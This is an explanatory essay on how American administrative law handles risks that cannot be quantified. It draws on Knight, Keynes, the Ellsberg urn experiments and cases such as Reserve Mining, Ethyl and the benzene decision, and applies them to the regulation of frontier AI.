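# Regulating technologies whose risks cannot be quantified: American law, expert opinion and frontier AI

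## What does it mean to say that a risk cannot be quantified?

American agencies usually justify a safety rule by estimating how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent. For some hazards, nobody can estimate the first two. This problem has come up for decades in administrative law, the law governing what federal agencies may do, including in disputes over drinking water and nuclear waste. Legal scholars have proposed various rules for handling it. The same problem now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

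In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson imagines scientists at a federal agency telling its head that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm to civilians. They cannot put a precise figure on the risk, but most researchers in the field believe the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. Tokson asks whether the agency or Congress should regulate the technology, or do nothing because the danger is uncertain. He thinks uncertainty is no reason to wait. He was answering the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

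Nobody in that dispute claims to have a precise number for the risk. But a risk can lack a number in different ways, and what a sensible agency should do depends a good deal on which one it faces.

### From risk to ignorance

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, sorts cases by how much the analyst knows. Risk, in the strict sense, is a possible harm to which someone can assign a probability, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some activity or a 2% chance of catastrophe. An agency can work with the 2% figure, alarming as it is.

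Under bounded uncertainty, analysts know only that the probability or size of a harm lies within a range. To use Sunstein's numbers, if 10 million people each face a chance of harm between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, an agency should expect between 250 and 500 victims, but it has no grounds for thinking the midpoint, 375, is a better guess than either end.

Under deep uncertainty, which many economists call Knightian uncertainty, analysts can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. As an example, Sunstein asks how likely it is that at least 100 million human beings will be alive in 10,000 years. He answers only that the probability is more than 0% and less than 100%, and he hedges even that. Ignorance is worse, because nobody knows even what kinds of harm to look for.

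The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. An agency that knows a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% has something very close to an ordinary risk, while bounds of 1% and 99% are nearly useless. Tokson's hypothetical falls somewhere between these extremes, but it is not obvious where. Scientists who call a danger "substantial" have ruled out a trivial probability, and researchers who call it "likely" may mean that it is more likely than not. Such words imply a minimum probability without giving a number. The head of the agency needs to find out whether there is any basis for that minimum.

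A probability estimate for such a risk will often rest on little evidence, for reasons Sunstein gives. The event may be new or unique, with no record of similar events. The hazard may come from a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, or so many factors may affect the result that any probability would be groundless. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that deep uncertainty exists. Sunstein defends the idea but grants that regulators seldom meet it in its pure form.

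### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from a theory of business profit. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight asked why firms make profits when competition should push prices down to costs. He argued that profit and loss arise from what no one can measure. Measurable risk cannot explain them, because a shipowner who knows that one voyage in a hundred ends in a wreck can include the wrecks in his costs, and so can his competitors. Knight therefore reserved the word "uncertainty" for what cannot be measured and wrote that measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

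Lawyers, however, like to quote a passage from John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article that defends his book of nearly the same name. In Keynes's sense, roulette is not uncertain and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, as are the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He says there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such things: "We simply do not know." Sunstein dates these words to 1921, the year of Knight's book, but they appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 1937.

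Keynes did publish a book in 1921, *A Treatise on Probability*, which may be how the slip arose. He and Knight also understood uncertainty somewhat differently. The economist Bill Gerrard, quoted by Sunstein, explains that Knight located uncertainty in the probability itself, while Keynes came to locate it in the amount of evidence behind a judgement. The difference matters when experts do offer numbers. Suppose two experts both say 10%, one after studying thousands of cases and the other on a hunch. A follower of Keynes would say that the second estimate is more uncertain.

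Keynes observed that people have to act even when they don't know what will happen, so they behave as if they had properly calculated the gains and losses. He was writing about investors, but an agency with a statutory deadline is in much the same position.

### Bets on unknown odds

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a rational person acts as if she attached a probability to every event, whether or not anyone has measured the odds. If he was right, people's bets would reveal the missing probabilities, and deep uncertainty would make little practical difference. Daniel Ellsberg (1961) attacked this view in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with thought experiments about urns. The law professor David Weisbach (2015) goes through these experiments bet by bet in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on legal decisions under deep uncertainty.

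A player chooses one of two urns, draws a ball and wins $10 if it is black. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn also holds 100 balls, each either red or black, but the player isn't told how many there are of each color. Many people choose the known urn. If they base that choice on a probability, they must think the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn is less than 50%.

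Now the prize goes to red instead, and the urns stay the same. Ellsberg expected the same people to choose the known urn again, which implies that they also put the chance of red in the unknown urn below 50%. But every ball in that urn is either red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%, and no single probability fits both choices. Economists call this preference for known over unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

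A version with a single urn shows the contradiction more exactly. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are yellow and the other 60 are red or black in unknown proportions. Offered a choice between $100 for drawing yellow and $100 for drawing red, many people choose yellow, whose chance they know to be one in three. When they then choose between a bet that pays on yellow or black and one that pays on red or black, many prefer red or black, whose chance they know to be two in three. The first choice implies that red has less than a one-in-three chance, and the second implies that it has more.

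The second offer differs from the first only in that black wins whichever bet the player takes. Under what Savage called the sure-thing principle, a prize that comes either way should not affect the choice. Ellsberg reported that a number of sophisticated people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after thinking through the conflict with this principle. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly, although people make them deliberately and in an orderly way.

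Weisbach takes a more mundane explanation from the economist Nabil Al-Najjar. People seldom face one-off gambles in life, so they may bring to the laboratory habits that suit repeated ones. Suppose a player draws twice, replacing the ball after the first draw. From the known urn she gets two reds a quarter of the time, two blacks a quarter of the time and one of each half the time. If she thinks every mixture in the unknown urn is equally likely, each of these results has a one in three chance. The average number of black balls drawn is the same for both urns, but the unknown urn produces the extremes more often. A player who merely dislikes ordinary risk would therefore avoid the unknown urn, and her behaviour would fit standard probability theory.

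Laboratories have reproduced Ellsberg's result many times, with students, children and even monkeys, but the aversion to unknown odds may be less common than this suggests. At a conference in Chicago in 2013, the economist Stefan Trautmann presented a review of this research that, in Weisbach's summary, found serious problems with it. When experimenters gave the same people both the two-urn and the three-colour problem, only about 12% were averse to unknown odds. About 26% were averse to risk but not to ambiguity, and more than 60% behaved almost at random. The aversion disappeared when subjects had no reason to fear looking foolish. It also disappeared, or even became a preference for unknown odds, when the event was improbable or the bet concerned losses. This makes it harder to apply the urn results to catastrophes, which are losses and may also be improbable. The published review, *Ambiguity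 attitudes* (2015), by Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, reports mixed results on how attitudes measured in the laboratory relate to behaviour outside it.

The 12% figure should not be generalized to everyone. *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports a representative survey in which 3,258 Americans chose between a box with known odds and one with unknown odds. Respondents won $15 if a purple ball came out of the box they had picked. The survey then adjusted the known odds, for up to four rounds, until each respondent was close to indifferent. On this measure, 52% were averse to unknown odds, 10% were neutral and 38% preferred them. Much of the gap between 52% and 12% probably comes from how aversion was measured. Dimmock and colleagues classified people by one series of choices between two boxes, whereas people counted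 in the 12% had to show the aversion across two differently built problems. The survey also found almost no link between aversion and poor understanding of probability, which suggests that the aversion is a real preference and not just confusion.

Other studies suggest that people differ widely in their aversion to unknown odds. Stahl (2014), in *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences*, found that the vast majority of his participants were not significantly averse. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, two of them with unknown odds, and found mild aversion on average. A model that includes a special attitude to unknown odds better described 42.9% of the subjects, while a model with a single set of probabilities better described 44.8%. The form of the question also matters. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I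 Disbelieve*, found the paradox much weaker when people ranked how strongly they disbelieved each outcome than when they placed bets.

So an agency that wanted to treat unknown odds as the public does would find no single public attitude to copy. The urn experiments do show that people can refuse to settle on one probability without being careless or confused. But whether a hazard is deeply uncertain depends on the evidence about that hazard, not on how people gamble. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could certainly be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer.

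### Arsenic and nuclear waste

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to limit the arsenic in drinking water. Large doses of arsenic are poisonous, but Weisbach wrote in 2015 that scientists did not know the dose-response curve for small doses, which shows how harm varies with the amount people take in. He did not expect them to find it, because a study would need far too many people to yield a reasonable estimate. If small doses are toxic, a strict limit prevents a great deal of harm and easily passes a cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected costs and benefits, usually in money. If small doses are harmless or even beneficial, the same limit may waste money. The EPA has to choose a limit without knowing which is true. It does know what kind of harm it is dealing with, and if small doses do no more damage than large ones, the evidence from large doses gives an upper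 bound on the harm. Arsenic is therefore a case of bounded uncertainty, though the bounds may be wide.

A bigger study might in principle settle the arsenic question, but the risk from nuclear waste is harder to quantify. Some of the radioactive materials in spent reactor fuel have half-lives of hundreds of thousands of years, which is how long half of the material takes to decay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure that this fuel does not endanger health or the environment over a period that, as Weisbach notes, is far longer than it can model. Physicists can measure the decay, but they cannot give the probability that water, moving rock or some future society will break into the store before the material has decayed, because no study can observe the next hundred thousand years.

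### Who decides, and who loses when the evidence runs out

An American agency can act against a danger only if Congress has passed a statute authorizing it to, and the wording of that statute often determines how sure the agency must be before it acts. To make a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. A valid final rule has the force of law. Before a major rule comes out, the White House budget office normally reviews it, along with the agency's analysis of costs and benefits.

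Companies or citizens' groups that a rule injures can then challenge it in court. The judges decide for themselves what the statute means; in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading whenever a statute was unclear. They have less freedom over the agency's handling of facts and policy. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, they are supposed to ask whether the agency reasoned adequately from its evidence, not whether they would have made the same choice. An agency that loses on this ground can often try again with better reasons.

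Deep uncertainty is a problem for this scheme because the court requires reasons, and the evidence may not favour any choice over another. Weisbach's example is the flat-tailed horned lizard. The Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether the species was threatened, which required an estimate of its population. The usual method, counting droppings, had been discredited, and no other existed. The Service did not list the species, and in *Tucson Herpetological Society v. Salazar* (2009) a federal appeals court rejected that decision because it lacked support. The law professor Adrian Vermeule has objected that, by the same reasoning, a decision to list the lizard would have been equally arbitrary. The Service could not avoid the problem by abstaining, since not listing a species is also a decision.

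When the evidence does not settle the question, as here, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof, because that side loses. An unreliable count leaves the lizard unprotected if its defenders must prove that it is in danger, but gets it listed if its opponents must prove that it is safe.

The default is what happens to a technology if nobody proves anything. A new drug stays off the American market until its maker produces evidence that it is safe and effective. Many other products can be sold immediately, until an agency makes a case against them. A default applies even when nobody has started a proceeding, whereas a burden of proof matters only once there is something to decide. If no statute covers the technology in Tokson's hypothetical, its developers can deploy it while the scientists still disagree about their estimates.

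An agency may also postpone its decision, which leaves the default in force in the meantime. Circular A-4 contains the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of rules. Its 2003 version, which Sunstein quotes, allowed an agency that was short of data to consider waiting for more, with the caution that delay has its own costs. In principle, the agency would weigh those costs against the value of the new information. Sunstein doubts that it usually can, because it lacks the information that the calculation requires.

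## When may an agency regulate a harm it cannot prove?

American courts have often allowed the government to act against a harm that nobody has proved, even one that probably won't happen. How much evidence they expect depends mainly on the statute the government is acting under. *Statutory Authority for Regulating Carcinogens*, an appendix to a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counts 21 laws that could be used to regulate cancer-causing substances alone. Most of the leading cases concern such substances, and the first of them began with an iron ore plant.

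### Fibres in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company crushed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at Silver Bay in Minnesota, took out the iron with magnets and washed the rest into Lake Superior. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*, Judge Myron Bright (1975) put the waste at about 67,000 tons a day and the workforce at about 3,000. The federal government sued in 1972 over ordinary water pollution. The case became about health in June 1973, when the plaintiffs argued that the waste contained fibres much like amosite, a form of asbestos. Duluth and other towns got their drinking water from the lake, and the people of Silver Bay breathed the plant's dust.

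After a 139-day trial with more than 100 witnesses, the judge ordered the plant to close at once. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the order while it considered the appeal. In *Minnesota v. Reserve Min. Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to lift the suspension. Justice William Douglas dissented, saying he could not see why profits should override a health hazard when the evidence was so evenly divided.

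Doctors already knew that asbestos dust caused cancer in people who worked with it. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had found three to four times the expected number of cancer deaths among asbestos workers, and two to three times the expected number of deaths from gastrointestinal cancer. But these workers had inhaled large amounts of dust, and no study of human populations had linked disease to swallowing the fibres. The plaintiffs argued that the workers had also coughed up and swallowed fibres, which would account for the extra gastrointestinal cancers.

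One witness, Dr Nicholson, used this theory to compare Duluth's residents with asbestos factory workers. He calculated that someone who drank the city's water for 18 years would swallow about two-thirds as many fibres as an asbestos worker swallowed in four. He assumed the water contained 25 million fibres per litre, twice the average the trial court found. A company witness made different assumptions and concluded that a resident would have to drink water with several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

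The trial court also sponsored a study of tissue from recently deceased people who had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years. Compared with samples from Houston, where the water had no such fibres, the Duluth tissue showed virtually nothing that could have come from the plant. Selikoff had testified beforehand that if the study found no appreciable quantity of fibres, he would tentatively conclude that there was no danger so far. The plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to settle the matter, and the judges agreed that the study was not conclusive.

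The court's own expert, Dr Arnold Brown, said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a physician he thought a known human carcinogen should not be in drinking water while nobody knew what level was safe.

The Eighth Circuit accepted both. It could not find that harm was more likely than not, or predict any rise in cancer, and found only "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". That was enough under the federal water pollution statute, which covered pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", because the judges unanimously read "endangering" as a precautionary word that includes potential harm. Because the evidence was weak, however, they weighed the unpredictable health effects against the predictable loss of a major employer when choosing a remedy. They gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste to a site on land, or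 a year to wind down if Minnesota refused it a site. The company had to start cutting its dust emissions immediately, because the evidence of harm from inhaled fibres was stronger.

The court said that the probability of harm from the water "must be deemed low" because it rested on a medical theory and not on a history of illness. That inference is doubtful, because thin evidence makes any estimate of the probability unreliable without making the harm improbable. Keynes drew the same distinction between a probability and the amount of evidence behind it. The tissue study was a much better reason to think the probability low.

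The wording of Reserve's state permit soon led to a different result. The permit forbade "material adverse effects" on the water, and the trial judge fined the company, reasoning that a reasonable medical concern amounted to such an effect. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co.* (1976), and upheld the penalties only because the waste had discoloured the water. It also confirmed that the dumping had to stop on July 7, 1977, unless the parties resolved their dispute over a land site.

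### Lead in gasoline

The judges in *Reserve Mining* had to weigh the evidence themselves, but in the dispute over leaded gasoline the EPA had already weighed it and written a rule. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and in 1973 the agency decided to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Manufacturers of lead additives challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

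Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large enough amounts or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also take in lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood does the same harm whatever its source, so researchers could not easily isolate the harm caused by lead from cars.

The EPA tried to estimate how much lead in the air would raise an adult's blood lead to 40 micrograms per 100 grams. It treated that as a warning level, although clear symptoms of poisoning usually appear only at 80 or more. In an older experiment, a volunteer had reached 40 by swallowing 600 micrograms a day, of which about 10%, or 60 micrograms, passed into his blood. An ordinary diet puts 20 to 30 micrograms a day into the blood, so the EPA calculated how much lead the air must contain to supply the other 30. An adult who breathes 20 cubic metres a day and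 absorbs 30% of the lead in it would absorb that amount if each cubic metre held 5 micrograms (20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30). The air in parts of several large American cities contained that much lead.

Two laboratory studies of volunteers produced results close to the calculated figures. Surveys of whole populations were less useful, because none measured how much lead people ate. The EPA also hypothesized that some small children were swallowing lead from cars, because the lead settles in street dust and many small children eat dirt.

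In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the manufacturers argued that the statute required proof of actual, or at least probable, harm. They won before a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, but the full court reversed five to four. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted the deep disagreement between the two sides. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that danger depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, with no fixed probability required. The public may therefore be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as from a greater risk of a lesser one. Wright relied heavily on the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Reserve Mining*, which had itself borrowed from his dissent at the panel stage, so the two precedents are less independent than they look.

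Wright described the necessary risk as inversely proportional to the harm. Taken literally, this means that a harm ten times as bad needs only a tenth of the probability to justify regulation. The rule helps an agency that has at least a rough idea of the probability, as the EPA had, but it gives no starting point to an agency that has none. Wright did not have to face that problem because the EPA had found a "significant" risk, which he thought was well above the showing that had been enough in *Reserve Mining*.

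Wright also described the evidence an agency may use. The EPA could draw conclusions from suspected relationships between facts, from trends, and from projections based on imperfect data, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The court's review was deferential and required only a rational basis for the decision. Wright admitted that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

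Judge Malcolm Wilkey, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, thought the dispute over "will endanger" was mostly semantic and objected mainly to the evidence. Every other government department the EPA consulted on its first two health papers had criticized its case. The White House science office saw no correlation between lead in the air and lead in the blood at the levels found in ordinary communities. A senior health official complained that the EPA had already decided on other grounds and now wanted to know whether health could be a reason to move faster. Wilkey added that several studies behind the final rule had arrived only weeks before it, too late for outside scientists to examine them properly. Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting separately, accepted that the statute was precautionary but wanted the danger, present or future, to have a demonstrable basis in fact.

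Wilkey had a point, since an agency that may choose among inconclusive studies can find support for almost anything. Wright conceded that this was true of the 10,000 pages of evidence in this case, but he answered that a conclusion is more likely to be right when more of these studies support it. That is true only if the studies don't all have the same flaw. Ten surveys that ignore diet could all be wrong for the same reason, which is why the two laboratory studies, the only ones that controlled or accounted for diet, mattered so much.

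Congress adopted Wright's view in 1977, when it replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" and left the EPA administrator to judge whether that standard was met. It put similar wording into other parts of the Clean Air Act, including the section on vehicle emissions that the Supreme Court applied to greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

### Benzene and the significant-risk threshold

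The Supreme Court gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) less leeway. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. High exposures to benzene cause leukaemia. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the main question was whether that fact alone could justify the new standard.

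OSHA had not tried to show how many workers would fall ill at the old limit of 10 parts per million. It reasoned that because nobody had established a safe level for any carcinogen, it should set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million in capital spending and lower the exposure of about 35,000 workers. The summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst.* (1980) calls the evidence of harm at the old limit "sketchy at best", but the Court thought it good enough to support keeping that limit.

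Five justices voted to strike down the rule, but for different reasons. Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic policy choice to the agency.

The plurality started from the statute's definition of a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". A workplace can be safe without being free of risk, it reasoned, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car. OSHA therefore had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk, and that a new limit would reduce it, before considering how low a limit industry could meet. OSHA also had the burden of showing that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk. Its policy had instead left industry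 to prove that some level was safe. Congress has placed that burden on producers in some other statutes but, in the plurality's view, not in this one.

Stevens explained "significant" with two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and they aren't directly comparable, because the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. If 200 million people each took one such drink a day, the first example would imply about 73 deaths a year.

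The plurality denied that it was putting agencies in a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or approach scientific certainty. It could use conservative assumptions, which err toward too much protection rather than too little, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. An agency could, for instance, assume that a chemical that causes tumours at high doses causes proportionately fewer at low doses, even though nobody had observed tumours at low doses.

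Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent that three colleagues joined, thought these concessions did not solve the problem. OSHA had found that benzene was dangerous even at low levels, but that even a rough estimate of the lives saved would require assumptions that much of the medical profession would consider absurd. The risk might turn out to be large, but the less scientists knew about a hazard, the harder it would be for the agency to make the required finding, and workers would remain exposed in the meantime. Marshall said that this put the burden of medical uncertainty on the people Congress had meant to protect. He warned that a demand for numbers would either paralyse the agency or push it into misleading the public with figures too speculative to mean much. But he was somewhat encouraged that the plurality seemed willing to do without numbers where they were not fairly possible.

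OSHA did learn to produce quantitative risk estimates. A note in a casebook on H2O, a platform for free legal textbooks, says that OSHA tried to make all its later rules conform to the plurality's opinion. For benzene, the agency prepared a quantitative risk assessment and adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987. The paralysis Marshall feared was therefore not permanent for benzene, but the old limit had stayed in force for seven more years. Benzene's risk was also fairly easy to estimate, because researchers could count leukaemia deaths among heavily exposed workers and extrapolate to lower exposures. They would have no such data for a hazard with no past victims.

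### Strict review in the Fifth Circuit

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had rejected the benzene rule before the case reached the Supreme Court. Two later Fifth Circuit decisions show how demanding a court can be even when an agency has quantitative evidence.

In 1982, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the use in homes and schools of a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde gas. The ban required substantial evidence that the foam posed an "unreasonable risk of injury". In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit applied that test and reviewed the ban more strictly than the D.C. Circuit had reviewed the lead rule.

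The Commission estimated that the foam could cause up to 51 cancers for every million people exposed, or about 1 in 20,000, which is between Stevens's examples. It reached this figure by putting the results of a rat experiment and measurements of the gas in people's homes into a statistical model. The judges objected that many of those homes belonged to people who had complained about the foam and so were not typical. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required", the court wrote, and it thought a single experiment with 240 rats was too small for such a precise estimate because 20 tumours more or fewer would have changed the result drastically.

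The Commission's other ground was that the gas irritated people's eyes, noses and throats. It had given no figure for how often this happened at the levels found in insulated homes, and the court held that an agency cannot call a risk unreasonable without predicting, at least in general terms, how likely the injury is. The court also rejected the cancer estimate as too precise for the data, and it struck down the ban. Giving a range that reflected the uncertainty might have avoided both objections, though the cancer estimate of "up to 51" was already an upper limit rather than a best guess. The ruling on cancer is also hard to reconcile with the benzene plurality's tolerance for conservative assumptions, and with *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC*, decided later that year, in which the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of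 science.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), nobody doubted that asbestos could kill. The EPA had spent ten years on a rule that banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future lives, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to have a reasonable basis for finding an "unreasonable risk", to support the rule with substantial evidence, and to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection.

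The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban. The EPA had compared a complete ban with no further action and had not properly examined the milder measures in between. It had also not looked hard enough at the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might not work as well. The judges considered the costs absurd for some products, pointing to $23.7 million spent to save less than a third of a life. The agency had counted benefits only up to the year 2000 and relied on later, unquantified ones to make up the difference. The court said that unquantified benefits may decide a close case but cannot outweigh large costs on their own.

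That last point matters a good deal under deep uncertainty, when nearly all of a rule's benefit may be impossible to quantify. An agency in that position would probably have lost under the statute as it then stood. Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the act in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

### Could a harm with no estimate pass?

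The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between these cases. A court reading "endanger" could accept a reasonable hypothesis about a serious harm. "Safe" employment led to a threshold of significant risk, and "unreasonable risk" required the agency to weigh likelihood against cost. But judges reading the same statute still disagreed. Stevens based his threshold on a definition that four other justices thought imposed no such threshold, and the judges in *Ethyl* largely agreed on the legal standard but split over whether the EPA had met it.

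Whether an agency could meet the benzene threshold without a probability depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces. Suppose scientists can show only that a worker's lifetime chance of dying from some exposure lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The agency should still win under this bounded uncertainty, because even the lowest figure matches Stevens's example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant.

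Now suppose the range runs from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10. The agency must show that the risk is more likely than not significant, and the range alone can't show that because it gives no reason to favour one part over another. The agency might adopt a pessimistic figure as a conservative assumption if reputable scientists support it. But the plurality allowed such assumptions for interpreting data, and it probably wouldn't accept one in place of data. OSHA had tried something similar when it assumed that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk, and it lost because that risk could still be insignificant.

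An agency with no estimate of the risk, not even a minimum, would very probably fail. Stevens did not require an exact figure, but he expected the agency to quantify the risk well enough to call it significant in an understandable way. It is unclear whether the agency could succeed by arguing that the harm would be severe. Both of Stevens's examples concern the death of one exposed person, and he did not say whether a much smaller probability would be enough for a disaster that killed millions. Wright's approach in *Ethyl* implies that it would, but an agency still has to show that the probability is not negligible.

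So to satisfy the benzene test, the head of Tokson's imaginary agency would need evidence that the danger has at least the minimum probability implied by the word "substantial". Repeating that her scientists use the word would not be enough. If her statute covered harms that "may reasonably be anticipated", a well-supported hypothesis of grave harm might suffice.

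## Who has to prove safety or danger, and what does that decide?

In the disputes over lead and benzene, the agency had to show that there was a danger. Congress could instead have made the companies show that there wasn't one. This choice hardly matters when the evidence is good, since either side can present the same studies and the answer will usually be the same. But it decides the result when the evidence is very thin, as it was for the flat-tailed horned lizard.

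### How probable must the danger be?

Suppose a technology is either safe or dangerous, and an agency must either restrict it or permit it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means restricting a technology that is in fact safe. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, which means permitting one that is in fact dangerous. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and permitting it has an expected cost of p × M. Restriction is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as saying

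p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm costs $10 billion (F) and a missed danger costs $990 billion (M), the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. At a 2% chance of danger, the agency should restrict the technology, even though 98 out of 100 such restrictions would be false alarms, because the expected cost is $9.8 billion if it restricts and $19.8 billion if it doesn't. The threshold reaches 50% only when the two mistakes cost the same. A statute that makes an agency prove that danger is more likely than not therefore treats a false alarm as just as bad as a missed danger, whether or not Congress thought of it that way.

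The agency doesn't need an exact probability to use this formula. If it knows only that p is between 2% and 30%, it should restrict the technology, because the whole range is above 1%. If the range is 0.1% to 0.5%, it should not restrict it. But if the range is 0.1% to 30%, or if there is no range at all, the agency can't use the formula to decide. On the same evidence, the technology then stays on the market if the agency must show that p is above 1%, and stays off it if the company must show that p is below 1%, because neither can prove its case.

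F and M are also guesses. If M, the cost of the missed danger, is $9.9 trillion instead of $990 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. F depends partly on how long the restriction lasts. Holding a safe product back for two years of testing costs much less than banning it forever, so a temporary hold can make sense at a probability that would not justify a ban.

### Approval before sale

In the 1930s, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had to test before selling, poisoned more than a hundred Americans. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The law professor Noah Sachs points out in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that an application under this law succeeded automatically unless the FDA issued an order against it. Since 1962 the company has needed the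 FDA's approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the FDA does nothing.

Pesticides also need approval before sale. The manufacturer has to show the EPA that its product will work "without unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and the agency asks for more than 100 scientific studies and tests.

By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the EPA for most other industrial chemicals, including those in toys, cookware and food packaging. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before it began making a new chemical, but it did not have to run any safety tests first. It could start production after the 90 days unless the agency had objected. Tens of thousands of chemicals already in use stayed on the market, and to restrict one of them, the EPA had to prove an "unreasonable risk".

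The pesticide and chemical statutes therefore used much the same standard but put the burden of proof on opposite sides, so doubt about safety kept a pesticide off the market but not an industrial chemical. According to Sachs, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals in the chemical law's first 35 years. He says the burden of proof crippled the law, but he mainly blames its requirement that the EPA weigh the costs and benefits of any restriction and find the least burdensome one that would work. The EPA lost its asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* largely because of that requirement, so the burden of proof can't explain all of this poor record.

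Congress changed the rule for new chemicals in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding about each one before production starts, and a missed deadline no longer lets the company go ahead. If the agency finds the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may begin. If there is too little information to judge, the EPA must issue an order that limits or prohibits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against such a risk. A lack of evidence used to help the manufacturer and now counts against the manufacturer. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has to find an unreasonable risk before it can restrict them.

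### The testing trap

The 1976 act let the EPA order companies to test their chemicals. But the agency first had to find, for each chemical, that the existing data were inadequate and that the substance either might present an unreasonable risk or exposed people to large amounts of it. It then had to write a rule, which took between two and ten years, and companies often challenged these rules in court. Sachs writes that in practice the EPA needed substantial information about a chemical's risks before it could demand the tests that would supply such information. By 2011, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered American commerce.

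Manufacturers had little reason to fill the gap themselves. A company gains almost nothing from a reassuring test of a chemical it can already sell. An alarming result could bring regulation or help people who sue the company for making them ill. The law professor Wendy Wagner, whom Sachs cites, calls the resulting lack of testing "strategic ignorance". A drug company has the opposite incentive. It can't sell a drug until it has the data, so it pays for clinical trials.

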